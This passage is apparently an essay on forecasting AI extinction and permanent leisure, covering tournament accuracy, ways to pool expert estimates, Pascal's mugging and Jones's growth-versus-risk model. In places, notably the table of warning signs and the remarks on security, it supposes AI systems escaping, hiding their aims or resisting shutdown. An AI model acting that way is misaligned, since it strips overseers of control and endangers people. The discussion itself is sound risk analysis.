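The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters'. A weak connection could still emerge later, since there were only 38 questions and many were about rare events that didn't happen.

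Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, finds the same underestimation of AI in forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about 28 years sooner, although mathematicians may take years to validate it. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

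Todd chose which forecasts to review, and progress in mathematics, programming and AI revenue comes partly from the same improvements in the models. The misses he lists are therefore closer to one large error than to many independent ones, but they are still a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than most forecasters did in 2024.

Knowing when powerful AI will arrive doesn't settle whether it will kill everyone. The two groups in the 2023 project gave almost the same probability to powerful AI by 2100, yet their final estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. That difference depended on their views about what goals AI systems would develop, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Predicting every test score correctly wouldn't show that a forecaster was right about any of these questions.

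Skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting leisure either. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right even though they underestimated the technology. Harford retells a story about a mainframe company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. Much of the demand turned out to be for laptops and games consoles. A forecaster could similarly be right about what machines will do and wrong about who will receive the income or whether people will stop working.

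More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is about labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another is whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will also have answers by then. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that proves right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about extinction by 2100.

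## How a forecaster should weigh the two claims

People have to decide what to think about AI long before 2100. A forecaster can use the same calculation for both claims, which makes it easier to spot assumptions that contradict each other.

### One calculation for both claims

The forecaster begins by restating each claim as an event with a deadline. The extinction claim becomes "no human is alive at the end of 2050." The claim of permanent leisure is harder to restate, because nobody can check permanence. In one workable version, most of the world's adults at the end of 2050 live on more than today's median income in rich countries, don't need a job to do so, and have lived this way for at least five years. Both statements describe the world on the same day, so they can't both be true.

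Next, the forecaster finds the condition the two claims share, which here is that by 2045 machines can do nearly every job, mental or physical, better and more cheaply than people. The forecaster estimates the probability of this condition once and uses it for both claims. Someone who assumes 80% when worrying about extinction and 30% when planning a pension is contradicting themselves. The example below uses 50%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2098, so the table also shows 25%.

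The forecaster then asks what would happen if such machines existed. All the numbers here are invented to show the method:

P(extinction, given such machines) = P(people lose control) × P(nobody survives, given that) = 20% × 20% = 4%

Given such machines, there is an 80% chance that people keep control. If they do, there is a 25% chance that a high income reaches most people, and if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives in time and lasts five years. The probability of permanent leisure, given such machines, is therefore 80% × 25% × 50% = 10%.

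A forecaster can start each estimate from base rates, adjust it with likelihood ratios, and finally account for whatever these leave out.

| State of the world at the end of 2050 | If such machines exist by 2045 | If they don't | Total, shared condition at 50% | Total, shared condition at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| People survive but have lost control | 16% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
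| Permanent leisure | 10% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 70% | 98% | 84% | 91% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each total is an average of the two columns before it, weighted by the chance that the machines exist. "Everything else" includes a world much like today's with better software, mass unemployment without income, leisure only in a few rich countries, and a terrible disaster that people recover from. A world where people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important belongs in the second row, because each future can count only once.

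Anyone who doubts that machines will surpass people in this way should lower both estimates, because both outcomes are less likely if they don't. The drop should be smaller for extinction because a less capable AI might still be deadly.

Doubts about human control instead raise the estimate for extinction and lower the one for permanent leisure. Suppose a reader closer to Soares puts the chance that the machines are built at 60%, the chance that humans then lose control at 90%, and the chance that everyone dies after that at 95%. Extinction then comes to about 51%, and permanent leisure falls below 1% even if the other estimates stay the same.

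Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% also shows when a forecast leaves out the outcomes between the extremes, as Amodei's two numbers did. Musk gave 80% to abundance and up to 20% to the destruction of humanity, which also leaves nothing for a future in which AI makes the world richer and most people still go to work.

### Combining experts who disagree

A forecaster who doesn't trust their own numbers may want to combine other people's. The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The ordinary average is about 10%. The main alternative is to convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean:

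combined odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of six, although they start from the same two opinions.

The case for the ordinary average is strongest when one expert is roughly right and nobody knows which. If there is an even chance that each group is right, the probability of catastrophe is halfway between their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds another. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the others 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but the geometric method gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling the numbers fixes the total, but the combined estimate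 for one event then depends on whether anyone asked about the others. Taking the ordinary average of several experts' versions of the table above avoids this problem, because the results still add up to 100%.

The ordinary average is also guaranteed never to have a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out. If two people give an ordinary event 20% and 0.12% and it happens, their scores average 0.82, while their averaged forecast scores 0.81. The geometric method has no such guarantee and would score 0.97 here.

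The case for the geometric mean is that it reflects how small a very small probability is. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, a tenth of their actual estimate, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believed it would buy tickets. Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. The experts with the most extreme estimates had usually seen the most evidence, so averaging log-odds worked better. The same commenter notes that averaging log-odds has also done better than the ordinary average on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus.

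Neither advantage clearly applies to this dispute. The two groups had discussed the same arguments for weeks, so the sceptics' low forecast doesn't show that they had seen more evidence. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of zero also makes the result zero unless someone else is certain of the event, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 0%. The ordinary average is better here, but only with sensible weights.

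The weights can matter more than the method. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses each expert's weight to represent how much the person combining the forecasts trusts that expert. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 10% weight gets 2.1% from the ordinary average and 0.2% from the geometric mean. The ordinary average is 17 times the sceptics' estimate, even though this person mostly agrees with the sceptics.

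Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to combining the estimates at all, because combining baseless numbers yields another baseless number. Averaging can't supply missing evidence, so it is often better to report a range. "Between 0.1% and 20%, depending on whether the sceptics or the concerned group are right" is less convenient than "10%", but it shows the disagreement. A decision-maker can then check whether the same choice makes sense at both ends of the range.

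### Drawing extremes without endorsing them

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted American output per head from 1870 to 2024 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, and extended the chart to 2050 with several possible lines. In one, output per head keeps growing at its historical 1.9% a year. In another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which leaves people only a few thousand dollars better off by 2050 than in the first. A third line rises steeply because machines end scarcity, and a fourth falls to zero because humans go extinct.

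Wynne and Derr call the two extreme lines hypothetical and write that there is "little empirical evidence" for giving either much weight. But a line on a chart doesn't show how likely its author thinks it is. The chart later spread among investors and policymakers, and the headline of Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* listed extinction, infinite wealth and slightly faster growth as if they were comparable. Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the extreme lines aren't based on a model.

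He is right, but leaving them out would have suggested that they were impossible. Printing a probability range beside each line would have solved most of the problem, because the warning would have stayed with the picture when people shared it.

### Why a small risk can justify a large cost

People insure their homes without expecting a fire, because the value of insurance depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. For the same reason, two people with very different beliefs about AI can sensibly support the same precaution.

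The loss is enormous even without counting future generations. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a typical value for an American life of about $10 million, which economists infer from how much money people accept to take small risks or pay to avoid them. A safety measure that cut everyone's chance of dying from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth about $10,000 per person, or a quarter of what the average American consumes in a year. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of working, it would still be worth $1,000. Jones's later paper on the question, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), begins with what the United States effectively "spent" during the Covid-19 pandemic.

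Anyone could win such an argument by making the stakes large enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 days and lose one, and because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

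In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour retells the story with human extinction at stake. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal's that a plague will kill everyone unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery needs £2 to finish a vaccine. The descendant thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that this is true. But if ten quadrillion people might live in the future, buying the pint saves an expected ten lives. Even if he allows for a 99% chance that something else will wipe out humanity later, it saves an expected tenth of a life.

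Worse, every action has some tiny chance of affecting whether humanity survives. Driving past an embassy might cause a crash that kills a peace negotiator. Pascal hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but the mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly. Someone who accepted this reasoning would have to decide even where to buy groceries by the effect on humanity's survival. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, preventing it is always everybody's top priority.

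One reply is that the estimates for AI are not that small. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but get confused at 1 in a billion. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, well within the range that engineers and insurers deal with. Nobody can show that this estimate is right, but that doesn't make the chance negligible.

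*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of value. A forecaster can apply that advice by asking whether a precaution is still worthwhile when only people alive today count, and whether good evidence shows it would reduce the risk. The pint fails both tests, but outside testing of AI systems could pass them. Large stakes alone don't justify a policy that might just as easily increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would.

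### Growth and extinction in one model

Precautions can also have a large cost if they delay something valuable. Jones, whose work on bottlenecks appeared earlier, compares the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

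*v* = *g* / *δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An extra year of AI brings growth worth *g* but costs *δ* × *v* in expected lost life, so the best stopping point is where the two are equal. Americans consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is now about 6.

If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk, *g* / *δ* is 10. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable, so *v* rises from 6 towards 10. How quickly it gets there depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as *γ* (the same quantity as *σ* in the rule for interest rates). When *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, but there is a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. When *γ*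 is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, *g* / *δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

His richer model has a single risk of extinction at the start and lets AI lengthen lives. Using AI is worthwhile if the risk is below

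1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI, if people survive).

The table gives the highest acceptable risk. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate, so life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
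| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of dying, because extra consumption can benefit a person only up to a limit. In the model, longer life has no such limit and directly offsets the risk of dying, so gains in life expectancy raise the acceptable risk far more than gains in wealth do.

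Caring more about the distant future doesn't always favour caution. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people count for more. But if it also lengthens lives, future people gain from that too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk exceeds 90%.

The illustrative table earlier gave a 4% chance of extinction if machines can do nearly every job. With 10% growth and no gain in life expectancy, that risk is acceptable at a risk aversion of 2 but not at 3. If a permanent loss of control is as bad as death, the relevant risk is 20%, and only the hope of much longer lives would justify it. People who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to build the machines.

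The model assigns no value to free time and gives everyone the same growth in consumption, so it leaves out some of the most important questions about permanent leisure. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so should accept more risk. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for growth of 10%, compared with about 1.7% for the average American. But that holds only if the growth reaches poorer people, who would bear the risk and gain nothing if it all went to the owners of the machines.

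Jones also notes that waiting might make AI safer, which his model doesn't allow for. Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and an August 2025 correction reports that pausing is best under some assumptions. Finally, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many would regard extinction as far worse, and they should accept less risk than his table suggests.

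### Choices that hold up under most outcomes

Some choices, such as saving for retirement, make sense across most of the range. Saving is pointless in only two rows of the illustrative table, extinction and permanent leisure, which total 7.4% even when the shared condition has a 50% chance. Someone who wrongly expects either extreme and doesn't save could be poor at 80, which is worse than having given up some holidays to save unnecessarily. People who take the risk of extinction seriously can still save somewhat less and put off fewer of the things they most want to do.

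Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Better security at AI companies would protect trade secrets and make it harder for a system to escape. Early detection of new diseases would be useful whether an outbreak came from an AI, a laboratory or an animal. A public fund that owned shares and paid everyone a dividend would bring in modest sums in an ordinary economy and much larger ones if income shifted from workers to the owners of machines.

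A commenter on their essay asks whether policies should also work if the risk is high. They should, and better security and disease monitoring might not be enough. If Soares is right, those measures would only delay human extinction. Governments can prepare for that possibility by working out how they would verify a halt in AI development. This planning costs little compared with imposing a halt.

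### What should change the estimates

An event is a useful sign only if it would change the forecast. In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the data from its 2023 project, a forecaster sees a 3% chance of AI doom and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. If her forecast of doom would still be 3% after such an attack, the attack is not a useful sign for her.

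If she would instead raise her estimate to 6%, she must also be ready to lower it if nothing happens. Her current 3% has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances:

3% = 0.15 × 6% + 0.85 × *x*,

so *x* is about 2.5%. A forecaster who plans to raise an estimate after bad news but never to lower it after good news is inconsistent.

Here are some signs, with the direction in which each should move the two estimates if the forecaster didn't already expect it:

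| Sign | Extinction | Permanent leisure |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems reliably finish months of varied work without supervision | Up | Up |
| Capabilities stall for several years despite rising investment | Down | Down |
| Cheap robots handle unfamiliar homes and building sites with little supervision | Slightly up | Up |
| Systems in ordinary use hide their aims or resist being shut down | Up | Down |
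| Outside researchers can reliably detect deception, even in systems more capable than people | Down | Up |
| Output surges while wages fall and nothing replaces them | Little change | Down |
| Countries guarantee everyone a lasting share of the income from machines | Little change | Up |
| Working hours fall quickly while incomes hold up | Little change | Up |

Evidence about capability alone should usually move both estimates in the same direction, because both claims depend on capability. A forecaster who sees a more capable model and raises only their estimate of extinction must also have become more pessimistic about human control or about who will receive the income, and needs separate evidence for that.
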